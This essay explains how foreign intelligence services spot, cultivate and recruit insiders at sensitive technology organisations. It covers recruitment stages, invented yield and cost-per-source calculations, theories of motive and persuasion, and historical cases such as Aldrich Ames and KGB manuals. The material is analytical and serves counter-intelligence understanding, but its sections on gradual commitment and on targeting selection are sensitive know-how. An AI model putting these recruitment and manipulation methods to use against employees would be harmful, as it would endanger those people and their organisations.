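# How Adversaries Approach and Recruit Insiders at Sensitive Technology Organisations, and How Often They Succeed

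## What a covert approach is and how its success can be measured

An approach is any contact meant to find out whether an insider might help an adversary, or to ask for that help. It is covert when the people behind it hide who they are or what they want. At a technology organisation, the insider may be an engineer, a researcher, a systems administrator or an outside contractor. The adversary may be a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group. Much of human intelligence, the information governments gather through people, depends on winning over insiders. It is hard to say how often approaches succeed, partly because people define success differently and partly because few outsiders see the whole process.

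The target of a covert approach is an insider. *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including its people, processes, information and buildings. *Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, gives an almost identical definition. Contractors and recent leavers therefore count, and the word implies no wrongdoing. An older British text, *Reducing Insider Risk*, from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, uses the word only for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. That definition, which NPSA's own data studies of 2009 and 2013 used, excludes an engineer who turns down a bribe. A researcher who starts from it can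 describe the people who did harm, but cannot say what share they made up of everyone with access.

An intelligence officer is an employee of an intelligence service who finds and directs sources. An agent is a person outside the service who secretly supplies it with information or help. MI5, in *How Spies Operate*, draws the same line, and warns that Americans often use "agent" for an employee of the FBI or CIA. The CIA's own Randy Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), nonetheless keeps the word for the person whom an officer recruits. (AI agents, which are programs, have nothing to do with either usage.)

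The officer often hides behind an intermediary or a cover company. An intermediary, known in the trade as a "cut-out" (International Spy Museum, *Language of Espionage*), is a person or firm that makes or maintains the contact so that the intelligence service stays hidden. A cover company is a real or invented business, such as a consultancy or recruitment firm, that hides who the client is. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Safeguarding Our Secrets* (2026), a bulletin on the site of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), its officials allege that Chinese military intelligence officers and their affiliates pose as recruiters for legitimate-looking firms and claim to be based in countries other than China.

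An insider who helps a foreign service may be a volunteer, a recruit or a placed insider. A volunteer makes the first move and offers secrets, a recruit agrees after someone else makes the first move, and a placed insider joins the organisation already intending to work for someone else. A service may refuse a volunteer's offer, because rival services sometimes send out a "dangle", a person under their control who poses as a willing source to trap the other side. The former KGB officer Victor Cherkashin, quoted in Mark Reagan's glossary *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), recalled that fear of dangles led both the KGB and the CIA to turn away countless volunteers.

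### Hacking, hiring and leaking

Hackers can take information without help from anyone inside. As MI5 points out, an officer can steal data over a network without leaving the desk, and the method is cheap, deniable and capable of yielding enormous volumes. CPNI argues that recruiting an insider becomes more attractive as organisations improve their physical and cyber security. Hacking and recruitment can occur in the same incident, but an employee who opens a malicious attachment by mistake has not been recruited. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* likewise distinguishes people who were tricked from people who were bribed.

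A rival that hires an engineer away normally does so under its own name, and the engineer stops working for her old firm. She may use her general skills in the new job, within the limits of her contract and trade-secret law. Asking her to bring files with her, or to stay in her old job and send them, is different from ordinary hiring. Researchers partly track this difference. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) lists insiders recruited or induced by outsiders (157 people, 14.0% of the cases) separately from those recruited or induced by competitors (29 people, 2.4%).

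Leaking to the press is also different, because the leaker wants the public to know and a foreign service learns the secret along with everyone else. Official categories can blur this distinction. A US Army regulation that Reagan reproduces classes both public disclosure and handing documents to any other unauthorised person as "deliberate compromise", so a total for that category may include both spies and leakers.

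### Secrets in files and secrets in heads

A technology organisation is sensitive when it holds knowledge that would give a foreign state or a criminal group a real advantage and that outsiders cannot buy or look up. Defence contractors are the obvious example, but the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) calls it a myth that only large and visible organisations attract thieves. It warns that a design or piece of software that took a life's work can be taken out of the country in minutes. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are files of this kind, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

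Much of what a competitor lacks was never written down. The US military's definition of scientific and technical intelligence, again in Reagan's glossary, covers engineering techniques and production methods as well as the characteristics of finished weapons. An experienced engineer knows which of forty settings matters, what her team tried and abandoned, and which supplier's supposedly identical raw material ruins the batch. She can explain this in conversation and answer follow-up questions without copying anything, so access logs won't record it.

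### The recruitment cycle from the engineer's side

Burkett's article, which is mainly an argument about motives, lists six stages through which an officer finds and runs an agent: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and ending the relationship or turning it over to another officer. These stages describe the officer's work, which the target sees rather differently. To illustrate the target's view, this section uses an invented engineer, Hanna, who develops heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades.

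Spotting means identifying people who could meet a need that analysts or policymakers have set. In Hanna's case, somebody takes her name from a conference programme and her job title from a networking site, and puts both on a list without her noticing.

In the assessing stage, the officer checks whether Hanna has the position and access to supply the information, and begins to judge her motives, weak points and suitability. Hanna receives a friendly message from a consultancy she has never heard of, asking if she would talk about trends in her field. The questions about her team and projects sound like small talk.

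Developing takes the longest in her account. She writes a short overview from published sources and receives the fee within days. The consultant remembers her son's exams and helps with a visa question, and she feels she owes him something. Burkett describes the officer moving from associate to friend, and later to sounding board and confidant. At some point the officer asks for something that is not public but looks harmless. Burkett's classic example is the internal telephone directory. Once a person has shared it, the officer can ask for more closely held material, citing the earlier help as a precedent. Burkett notes that this need not involve blackmail, since most people like to act consistently with what they have already done.

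Recruiting is the stage at which Hanna agrees to work for the service. By now she has probably guessed that the client is no ordinary market-research firm. If someone asks her outright to work for the service, agreeing means admitting what she has half known for weeks. But she may never be asked, and several of the US definitions Reagan collects allow for a recruit who accepts tasks while "unwitting" of the government behind them.

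Handling is the working relationship, which consists of tasks, debriefings, and training in how to keep the contact hidden. Hanna has to prepare for secret meetings while still doing her job well, because the job gives her access. Burkett writes that agents often stop producing, or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact. The relationship may end when the consultant introduces a "colleague" who takes over, or when a message goes unanswered.

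Other practitioners divide the process differently. James Olson, a former chief of CIA counterintelligence, separates the pitch from a later step of formalising the arrangement, while Victor Marchetti and John Marks, in their book on the CIA, add a stage in which the service tests the new agent's loyalty and reliability. A service that counts a recruit when the target says yes will record more successes than one that waits for the tests. Volunteers also do not follow the usual order. When the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, he intended to sell information once, for $50,000, and the KGB began developing him after he had already delivered it.

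### From messages to sources

Whether the approach to Hanna succeeded depends on which result counts as success. A recruiter might count her first reply, or her acceptance of the first paid task. Her employer would date the damage from the first piece of protected information she handed over. MI5 says that foreign intelligence services typically want agents who can provide a reliable flow of information over a sustained period. A criminal who needs one file may not care how long she remains a source. The yield of an approach, meaning the share of approaches that reach a given result, is therefore meaningful only when that result is stated.

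For approaches that begin with a message and a paid report, the expected number of sources is a product:

people approached × share who reply × share of those who accept a paid task × share of those who hand over protected information

Each share applies only to the people who remain from the previous stage. As an invented example, suppose an operator writes to 10,000 people and 5% reply, which leaves 500. If 10% of those accept a paid writing task, the operator has 50 writers. If 5% of the writers hand over protected information, the operator gets an average of 2.5 sources, or one per 4,000 messages. Because results vary by chance, about one such campaign in twelve would produce no source if everyone decided independently.

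Whether a yield of 0.025% counts as failure depends on what the attempts cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each message costs $1, each reply takes $50 of staff time, and each paid writer produces one report for $1,000. The last figure is within the range of real payments, which the IC3 bulletin puts at a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The campaign then costs $85,000, or $34,000 per source, which is little compared with what it can cost to develop a working industrial process. Changing one rate at a time gives the following.

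| Invented scenario | Replies | Paid writers | Sources | Cost per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 500 | 50 | 2.5 | $34,000 |
| Reply rate rises to 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | $32,000 |
| Share accepting a paid task rises to 20% | 500 | 100 | 5 | $27,000 |
| Share handing over protected information rises to 10% | 500 | 50 | 5 | $17,000 |
| Share handing over protected information falls to 1% | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | $170,000 |

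Doubling any rate doubles the number of sources, but changing the last rate affects the cost per source much more than changing an earlier one, because by then the operator has already paid for the messages, staff time and reports. A better choice of whom to write to can save the operator far more per source than a better-written job advert, which saves little.

The rates also depend on one another. An operator who writes to more people soon runs out of promising ones, and all the rates fall. An officer who hand-picks 100 people and gets rates of 50%, 20% and 25% also ends up with 2.5 sources, but with a hundred times the yield. Careful selection alone may therefore explain a high yield, and a low yield doesn't show that little harm was done.

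None of this shows whether the source lasts. Reagan quotes Joseph Wippl, who spent 35 years in the CIA, as estimating that of every ten agents recruited, eight drop out because they lose their access or tire of the commitment, one becomes a problem, usually a security problem, and one is productive, perhaps for decades. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb about traditional recruitment, so it may well not hold for mass messaging. If it did, the invented campaign would need 40,000 messages for each productive agent.

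### Which stages outsiders can see

Nobody outside the operation knows every term of that product. Counter-intelligence services, which detect and disrupt foreign spying, count mainly the approaches that somebody reports. The US Defense Security Service, for example, based its published trend analysis on suspicious contact reports from defence contractors. The number of approaches such counts miss is uncertain. *Economic Espionage*, a behavioural study by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, sent employees three increasingly blatant messages modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries and found a reporting rate of no more than 39%. If that rate held elsewhere, 390 reports would imply at least 1,000 approaches.

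Court cases cover the agents who were caught and charged. They leave out people who read a message, felt uneasy and deleted it, or who wrote one harmless report and declined the next. These refusals mostly go unrecorded, except perhaps in the files of the service that made the approach, so the total number of approaches, which is the denominator of any success rate, is missing. Carnegie Mellon's figure of 14.0% is the share of known malicious insiders whom outsiders recruited. It would be the same whether the outsiders who recruited those 157 people had approached 200 others or 200,000.

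Dividing court cases by reported approaches does not give a reliable success rate either, because the two numbers mostly count different people. Most people who report an approach have refused it, and most who end up in court never reported one. Unreported approaches make the rate too high and uncaught agents make it too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

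## Theories of why insiders agree to spy

Intelligence services have long tried to predict who will agree to spy when approached, and their best-known theory is a list of motives. Later writers, several of them publishing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, looked at how officers persuade people, or at what had gone wrong in a spy's life before the first contact. Nearly all of them based their theories on spies who had been caught, which limits what an employer or a recruiter can learn from the theories about everyone else.

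### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

American case officers, the intelligence officers who run agents, sum up the usual motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. According to Inverse, the KGB defector Stanislav Levchenko described the term in 1988 as an American mnemonic for the weaknesses a recruiter could exploit.

Some insiders spy for money. In 1935 Captain John King, a cipher clerk at the British Foreign Office, had a small salary, no pension, and a son and a mistress to support. Henri Pieck, who worked for Soviet intelligence and posed as a businessman, approached him, and King became a Soviet source. Money ranks first in most counts of motives among Americans caught spying, but American doctrine has not always favoured offering it. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, told its recruiters "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE" in a list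 of advice that Burkett reproduces.

Ideology covers people who spy for a cause. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba for more than 16 years, and Cuba paid her no salary. Kim Philby, once a candidate to lead Britain's MI6, took no pay from the Soviet Union. Burkett writes that most CIA recruiters truly respect only ideological agents, and that counter-intelligence officers fear them more than paid ones.

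Compromise means blackmail or some other threat. A service may catch an official in an affair or arrange one. Sometimes the target gets into trouble unaided and asks the service for help. Burkett thinks compromise produces poor agents, and CIA training discourages it. Someone who cooperates out of fear tends to be resentful and to do just enough to avoid punishment. He may also betray or attack the officer, who has to meet him in a foreign country where both may be breaking the law.

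The ego motive is mostly wounded pride. Burkett's examples include a military officer passed over for promotion because he would not play politics, and an intelligence officer sidelined for drinking. Some people read the E in MICE as excitement, but he considers excitement a weak motive, since an agent's life is usually dull.

Burkett objects that MICE may explain why people start spying but does little to explain why they are still copying documents ten years later. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the CIA from 1953, had a wife and a mistress to support, but he probably received only a few thousand dollars in all. Burkett thinks the money mattered less than Popov's bond with his case officer, who shared his anger at what the state had done to the peasants and reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Case officers who believe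 that money explains everything may also do harm. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war case officer, who had often seen colleagues cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline and get unreliable information in return.

Jonna Mendez, a former CIA officer, defended MICE in The World's *At the center of most spy scandals* (2016), arguing that it will stay relevant as long as people run out of money or have trouble with their egos. She is probably right about how recruiters find an opening. This is compatible with Burkett's criticism, which concerns what happens afterwards.

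### Six principles of persuasion

As a replacement, Burkett proposes RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to agree.

Reciprocation is the urge to return a favour. New CIA officers learn to have food and drink ready at every meeting, even a short talk in a moving car, usually without being told why. A concession can create the same sense of debt as a gift. A Boy Scout once asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar circus ticket and then, before he had answered, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he does not like chocolate. An officer who drops a large request and makes a smaller one relies on the same reaction.

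The officer's authority may come from a government post, or from appearing to be a successful businessperson who can hire consultants and pay them well. The officer creates scarcity by hinting that the opportunity will soon be gone, perhaps because superiors want proof that the relationship is worth keeping. Liking grows through shared interests and flattery, until the officer seems like one of the few people who understand the target. Social proof is harder to supply because spies don't see other spies at work, so the officer describes what earlier partners did and how well it turned out.

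Commitment and consistency come closest to explaining why people continue spying. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to confess on film that they had dropped germ bombs, by Burkett's account without threats or torture. They asked prisoners to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then to write the admission down, expand it and defend it. Some of the men came to believe, for a time, that they had committed war crimes. A recruiter who asks an insider for an internal telephone directory relies on the same gradual commitment, because refusing the next, slightly larger request means admitting that it was wrong to agree to the earlier ones.

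Burkett calls his model more empirical than MICE, and in one sense it is, because decades of laboratory and field experiments support Cialdini's principles. But those experiments mostly concern requests with little at stake, such as buying a chocolate bar, and the airmen were prisoners. Burkett gives no figures for how often officers succeed when they follow the principles or when they ignore them. The principles also fit almost any friendly relationship once we know how it ended. We would need experiments and records of refusals to know whether they apply to a request that could lead to prison.

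### How Aldrich Ames became a continuing source

Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, who planned to make a single sale to the KGB but spied for nine years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) puts his income from spying at about $2.5 million.

Ames was then head of the counter-intelligence branch for the CIA's Soviet operations. He had permission to meet Sergey Chuvakhin, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, supposedly to assess him as a possible CIA source. He was also going through a divorce. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the separation agreement required him to pay his wife $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of card and other debts. The total of $45,950 was close to the $50,000 he decided to ask for.

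On 16 April 1985 Ames left an envelope at the embassy for the KGB's senior officer there. It described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA but whom the CIA believed the KGB controlled. Ames reasoned that the information was worthless because he was selling Moscow its own double agents. On 15 May a KGB officer took him into a private room and passed him a note agreeing to the price and proposing Chuvakhin as a continuing intermediary. Chuvakhin handed over the cash two days later.

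Accounts of the next step conflict. Victor Cherkashin was the KGB's second-in-command and counter-intelligence chief in Washington (Los Angeles Times, 1997). In his memoir, which Burkett follows, Cherkashin tells Ames that the KGB's only concern is Ames's safety, and that it cannot protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames writes down nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union on a notepad and tears off the page. Burkett reads the scene as an example of RASCLS, because Cherkashin flatters Ames, offers him protection, makes him a partner in keeping himself safe, and never threatens him.

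Ames gave American investigators a different account. On 13 June, without prompting from the KGB or any promise of more money, he wrapped five to seven pounds of secret documents in plastic bags, carried them out of CIA headquarters and gave them to Chuvakhin in a Georgetown restaurant, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2015). The papers identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on Soviet affairs. Ames said he had thought he was finished after the first payment, but then felt he had crossed a line and could never go back. He said he spent the following weeks as if sleepwalking, yet convinced that there was "as much money as I could ever use".

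Both men had a stake in how the story was told. Cherkashin was selling a book whose subtitle credits him with recruiting Ames. Ames was a convicted prisoner explaining himself, and he told the FBI that he had left his first letter open-ended so that the Soviets would expect more, which is hard to reconcile with a one-time deal. The Senate committee could draw on FBI debriefings and a CIA inquiry of more than 450 pages, so its account of how the documents changed hands is safer to rely on. In both versions, one reason for naming the sources was that any of them might have exposed Ames, but the versions differ over who thought of it.

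That difference matters for yield. Either a skilled officer turned a single sale into a long relationship, as Cherkashin claims, or Ames is right that his first crime was enough to keep him spying as long as the KGB paid promptly and left a channel open. If Ames is right, gradual commitment can work without anyone managing it. Money also explains more of this case than Burkett allows, since by May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames over $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000.

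### Personality, crisis and opportunity

The psychologist Ursula Wilder's theory starts with the spy's state of mind before any intelligence officer is involved. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017) argues that a self-interested spy needs a vulnerable personality, a life crisis and an opportunity. The model does not cover people who spy reluctantly out of conscience. Wilder first set it out in a classified 2003 article, which the CIA has since released.

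She and other psychologists find psychopathy, narcissism and immaturity in caught spies, with grandiosity common to all three. Many people have some of these traits and never commit a crime, but in spies the qualities that usually offset them, such as empathy or a habit of thinking ahead, are weak or missing. William Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977, aged 22, hoping to be a case officer, but had to settle for a post in its operations centre. After resigning under pressure, he sold the Soviets a manual for the KH-11 spy satellite for $3,000. He imagined that this contact would persuade the CIA to use him as a double agent, and he told a former colleague about it. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

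People in a crisis focus on the immediate trouble, and a crime can look like the way out. One evening in 1983, Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, went drinking alone after everyone he invited had declined. He was angry with his family and his supervisors and was thinking about suicide. In one bar he read about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to China and received a parade, and he took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie to defect to East Germany. The officers he met there persuaded him to return to his base as a spy. Like Ames, he had offered one act and ended up in a longer arrangement. In his case, the persuasion is clear from his own memoir.

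Opportunity means access to secrets and a buyer who seems safe. Some intelligence services also create the crisis, for instance by running up a target's gambling debts. Once the target is spying, handlers try to keep the agent's life calm, because an agent in turmoil makes mistakes.

Wilder's later article extends the model to leakers. She argues that their personalities and crises are much the same as those of spies, but that the internet has made opportunities far easier to find, since a leaker can reach a publisher within minutes and news sites invite anonymous submissions. Leakers also lack a handler to steady them. Many want attention, and when they get it they tend to disclose more until somebody identifies them.

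A weakness of the model is that the crisis can be invisible. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994, had a good career and a solid middle-class income, and Wilder finds his crisis in private humiliation at having no savings. Wilder may be right, but anyone who searches a spy's life closely enough after an arrest will find a similar crisis, and would probably find one in the lives of many of the spy's colleagues too.

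### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, add the employer's response to the explanation. Their path has four parts, which tend to build up roughly in order. Predispositions come first, such as a psychiatric disorder, a record of broken rules or risky friends. Personal, professional or financial stressors follow, and then concerning behaviour, such as security violations or quarrels at work. Finally, the organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the signs or by acting so harshly that it makes matters worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

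Ames fits every part of this theory. He drank heavily and had left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. He had debts and a failing marriage. He hid a relationship with a foreign national from his superiors in Mexico City. When he decided to marry her, counter-intelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post, but the Senate committee found no record that anyone acted on the recommendation. Yet his managers rated his work excellent just before he volunteered to spy. He also said the directorate had many far worse drinkers, and if so, drinking could not have singled him out.

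Shaw and Sellers cite figures with the same problem. In one study of insiders, 78% had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over protected information. These included poor reviews, stressful surroundings and disputes with other people. Nobody can say whether 92% is high without knowing how many ordinary employees would report such an experience over the same period. The rise from 78% to 92% may only reflect the extra time, or the strain of the secret contact.

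Even with a good comparison, spies would be hard to identify because they are so rare. Wilder notes that the FBI arrested 20 across 1984 and 1985, the peak years, and that about 1.22 million Americans held active top secret clearances in 2015. Suppose 20 of those holders were spies, and a questionnaire flagged 90% of spies and only 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18 spies and about 61,000 innocent people, so a flag would be useless as grounds for suspicion. It might still be useful to a recruiter, because each flagged person would be about 18 times likelier than the average holder to be a spy, and a wasted approach does less harm than a false accusation. Shaw and Sellers suggest using the method this way, to keep a running score of whether a prospective agent is open to recruitment or too risky to take on, but they admit that nobody has shown it can predict well.

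In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw later added to the pathway stress from mergers and redundancies, community-wide stress such as the pandemic, and immaturity. Security practitioners suggested many of the changes, and Shaw calls the changes useful hypotheses. With each addition, the pathway also fits more people who will never do any harm.

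### Weighing gain against loss

Burkett says that a potential agent has to conclude that the benefits of spying outweigh the costs. Written out, the condition is that a person agrees if

G > p × L + M

where G is the expected gain, p the chance of capture as the person judges it, L the loss if that happens, and M the moral cost, meaning how bad the act would feel even if nobody ever found out.

Suppose a stranger offers Hanna, the invented coatings engineer, $20,000 for a protected file. She puts the chance of capture at 3% and values her career and liberty at $1 million, so the risk costs her $30,000. She would need another $100,000 to overcome her scruples, so she refuses. After a year of paid reports and small favours, she has already shared things she shouldn't have and faces a 2% chance of capture even if she stops. Handing over the file would raise that to 3%, so the added risk costs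 her $10,000. If her scruples have shrunk to $5,000 because the request looks much like the last one, her total is $15,000 and the $20,000 is now enough. Gradual commitment works here by weakening her scruples and by exposing her to a risk she cannot remove by stopping.

A threat makes refusing worse for the insider, so the service can pay less. How much worse depends partly on the employer. If Hanna can report what she has done and keep her job, the threat is much weaker.

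The condition is harder to reconcile with people who spied for little or no money. If Kampiles valued 40 years in prison as a loss of $2 million, his $3,000 was worth taking only if he thought the chance of capture was below 0.15%, and any moral cost would lower that threshold. He told the FBI that he had wanted glamour and excitement as well as money. Carney said he felt he was slapping his supervisors in the face each time he took information out. Montes and Philby believed in the other side, so the moral cost of spying was presumably negative for them, because refusing would have troubled them more.

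The condition fits all these cases, but only because we can add glamour, revenge and belief to the sum after we know what the person did. We can use it to make definite predictions only about changes, for example that fewer people should agree when the chance of capture rises. Nicholson's case does not fit easily even with that prediction, because Ames's arrest prompted him to start spying. He noticed how long and how profitably Ames had spied, and thought he would be better at avoiding capture.

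### What the theories predict about yield

None of these writers gives a success rate, but their theories imply different answers about which approaches should work. The table below lists those answers.

| Theory | Cold offer or slow acquaintance | Threat or reward | Contented or aggrieved staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | A cold offer works if it meets an existing need | Both can work, though threatened agents do less | Aggrieved staff agree more often |
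| RASCLS | Slow acquaintance does much better | Rewards and friendship do better | Contented staff may agree too, given time |
| Wilder's model | Timing matters most, and an offer made during a crisis does best | Either works if it looks like a way out | Vulnerable people in a crisis agree; few others do |
| Critical path | Approaches do best after stress and bad management | No clear prediction | Aggrieved staff agree far more often |
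| Cost-benefit condition | Slow acquaintance helps if it lowers scruples or perceived risk | Threats and rewards of equal value work equally well | Aggrieved staff need less money |

It would count against RASCLS if, among people with similar access, plain cash offers from strangers worked as well as long friendships. The cost-benefit condition would fail if large changes in pay or perceived risk did not change how many people agreed. MICE is harder to refute because almost any reason fits one of its categories, but it would lose its practical value if debts and grudges recorded before an approach did not help predict who would agree.

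Evidence that spies had no more crises or troubled personalities than matched colleagues would count against both Wilder's model and the critical path. Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." A fair number of stable, contented recruits would contradict that claim. An investigator would have to judge their stability from records made before the arrest.

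The case of Sharon Scranage complicates Burkett's view of threats. She was a CIA secretary in Africa from 1983 to 1985, and the man who became her handler drew her into an affair, intimidated her and cut her off from her colleagues. By Burkett's account of coerced agents, she should have given as little as possible, but she gave so much that the CIA had to move numerous agents and their families to safety. However, her handler mixed fear with affection, so her case doesn't show what fear alone would have achieved.

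Refusals are the evidence most needed to test these theories, and Wilder's account of the US Navy spy John Walker includes one. Walker tried to recruit four people close to him, and his friend, brother and son agreed. His daughter, a soldier, refused, although he offered her a great deal of money, gave her $100, kept asking, and later sent $500 as an advance. Three out of four is a very high success rate, as one would expect from a recruiter who had known his targets for years. But the daughter refused despite having the same father and the same kind of offer as the son who agreed, and despite going through a divorce and losing custody of her only child at one point.

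## What intelligence services' own files show

Intelligence officers usually have to document their recruitment attempts, because headquarters must approve and fund each approach and expects a report whether or not the target agrees. A service's own files can therefore include refusals like that of John Walker's daughter, which seldom appear in court cases. Most of the files that outsiders can read come from the Soviet bloc. Western services obtained some Soviet papers, and the archives of East Germany's secret police opened after the state collapsed. But officers wrote these papers to satisfy their superiors, and in 1990 East German officers destroyed most of their files on foreign spying.

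### The KGB's manual on recruiting Americans

The KGB printed only 100 copies of its manual on recruiting Americans, according to The Daily Beast's *Inside the KGB Playbook to Recruit Americans*. A Western security service obtained one, and the journalist John Barron published much of it in 1974 as an appendix to a history of the KGB. The CIA's *KGB Training Manual on Operations against Americans* (1968) is a cover memorandum for three copies of what appears to be the same text. The manual's case histories give the Americans false names, but the FBI identified some of them, so at least part of the material describes real operations.

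*The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, a manual by Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues, includes major laboratories and scientific centres on a list of targets that begins with the President's cabinet. It tells officers to look for employees of private firms with access to secret technical information, and for students who may later get government jobs. The officer should first establish a person's likely motive. For government employees, the possible motives include sympathy for the Soviet Union, resentment of official surveillance, money trouble and a secret that could cost them their job, which is close to the American MICE list. For scientists and specialists, the manual gives only two motives and does not include blackmail. Some want to sell their firm's technical secrets, and others want scientific contact with Soviet representatives, especially if they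 once emigrated from Russia.

The manual also describes the average American as someone who sees money as the only guarantee of freedom and does not much care how he gets it. But it warns that because Americans live well, no US government employee will collaborate "for a pittance".

In one of the manual's cases, a KGB officer met an American with the cover name "Putnam" on another Soviet officer's recommendation. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for Americans with security clearances, the officer built up trust over a series of meetings before raising any intelligence business. The case of "Beys", retold by The Daily Beast, is more revealing because the KGB nearly gave up on him. Beys worked for the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster. A KGB officer traced him through his car's number plate and struck up a conversation in a drugstore. Beys invited the officer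 to dinner, criticised the West and asked whether a Soviet journal might print an article of his under a pen name. A journal took it and paid him $100. Hanna, the invented coatings engineer, did the same kind of harmless paid work for her consultant.

The KGB then began to suspect that Beys was a plant. His opinions did not fit his job, his wife worked for a military attaché, and he kept offering material without being asked. After the FBI questioned him, he broke off contact for weeks, then came back and asked for more money because of the risk. The KGB kept him on, and he supplied a report on American plans in the Middle East and details of the Voice of America's finances and programming. Nearly everything that made him look like a plant would also have fit a good source, which helps explain why services turn away so many real sources.

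Bruslov and colleagues chose their cases to teach beginners, so the cases show what can work but not how often. According to The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018), the KGB admitted in a later secret overview, from 1988, that officers at Soviet missions were finding US officials harder and harder to recruit because American counter-intelligence had more staff and better equipment.

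### Volunteers and cold approaches

Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had a different problem, which was that its officers were turning volunteers away. Its chief, Ivan Serov, complained about this in *Work With Walk-ins* (Serov, 1962), an internal lecture that the CIA later obtained. He said that until about two years earlier, officers had assumed that every offer was a trap. According to Serov, they rejected most volunteers and told Moscow only afterwards, when it was too late to correct a mistake.

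They had some reason to be cautious. Serov says that most of the people who regularly came to Soviet embassies brought worthless documents or "inventions", and that counter-intelligence services sent some of them to find out which diplomats were spies. One man in Copenhagen offered information on missile sites after selling Soviet officers in Paris reports of little value. An American soldier in Latin America sincerely wanted to help and made a second trip to the embassy, but he had no access to secrets. Serov calls that operation a waste of effort.

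Other volunteers were worth having. An American walked into the Soviet military attaché's office in Washington, showed an officer the cover of a top-secret document and sold him the contents for $50. He later delivered many valuable papers. A heavily indebted gambler from an important military establishment in a NATO country also became a regular agent, although he disliked communism, came to meetings drunk and kept threatening to stop unless the GRU paid him more. But in 1959 the GRU and KGB chiefs in Vienna turned away a man who said he was a Spanish journalist and offered them plans of American bases in Spain. After consulting an embassy counsellor, they told the man that the Soviet Union had no interest in such plans and only wanted Spaniards to be rid of Franco. He left angrily to look for another buyer. Serov thought this was plainly wrong, since nobody had looked at the plans.

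Some volunteers changed their minds. A man whom Serov calls Tom wrote to a Soviet embassy after leaving a government agency, which the CIA's editors believed was the CIA. At the second meeting, a GRU officer suggested that he take a job at a defence establishment and supply information from there. Tom came to one more meeting, missed the next, and then told the officer he wanted no further contact. A count of volunteers would include him even though he never became an inside source.

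KGB officers still feared traps after Serov's lecture. In 1973, those in Mexico City turned away Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, because his offer looked too good to be true. Agee went to the Cubans instead, and they shared his information with Moscow. Oleg Kalugin, then a senior KGB counter-intelligence officer, recalled cursing his colleagues as he read the reports.

Western services approached Soviet officials more directly. *Spy Swap*, a book on Russian intelligence, describes COURTSHIP, a joint American programme whose officers made a "cold pitch", an offer without any prior acquaintance, to almost any KGB or GRU officer they could identify. According to the book, the programme gained about twenty sources within five years, most of them volunteers. Cold pitches can therefore account for fewer than ten, or under two a year, from an unknown number of attempts. Some of the volunteers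 may also have resulted indirectly from pitches, because a Soviet officer who heard of one would learn that the Americans were willing to talk and might contact them later.

The CIA's editors remarked that the Soviet difficulties with volunteers were "not unlike our own". Serov lost his post in 1963, after the KGB arrested one of his officers, Oleg Penkovsky, who had volunteered to spy for the Americans and the British.

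On both sides, volunteers supplied much of what the services valued. A person who volunteers has already decided that the gain outweighs the risk, so the officer can skip most of the recruitment cycle but still has to find out whether the volunteer is genuine and has access. Services often got this wrong, which limited what they gained from volunteers, just as refusals limited what they gained from approaching people.

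### How East Germany found sources in West German industry

East Germany's foreign intelligence branch, the HV A, was part of the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, estimates that about 12,000 West Germans worked for the Stasi over the forty years Germany was divided, about 3,000 of them in the late 1980s. They ranged from petty criminals and neighbourhood informers to business people who smuggled advanced technology. About a quarter were women.

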